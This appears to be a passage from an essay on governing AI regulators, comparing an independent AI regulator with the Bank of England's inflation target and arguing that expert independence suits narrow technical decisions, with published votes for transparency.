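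Central banks usually have a target. The Bank of England has set British interest rates since 1997, but an elected minister sets the inflation rate it must aim for, now 2 per cent. Statisticians publish actual inflation every month, so anyone can see whether the bank is meeting its target. No government has given an AI regulator a comparable target for catastrophic risk, and years without a catastrophe would not show whether the regulator had been careful or lucky. If politicians made such a regulator independent today, they would be giving it the choice of target as well as the technical work of meeting it.

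The argument for leaving decisions to experts is more convincing when the decisions are narrow, such as whether a company's test met a published standard or whether a model has crossed a limit politicians have already set. A minister who wants a factory or a data centre has a reason to interfere with these decisions and little expertise to contribute. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes how each member voted, and an AI regulator could do the same, so the public would know when its experts disagreed.
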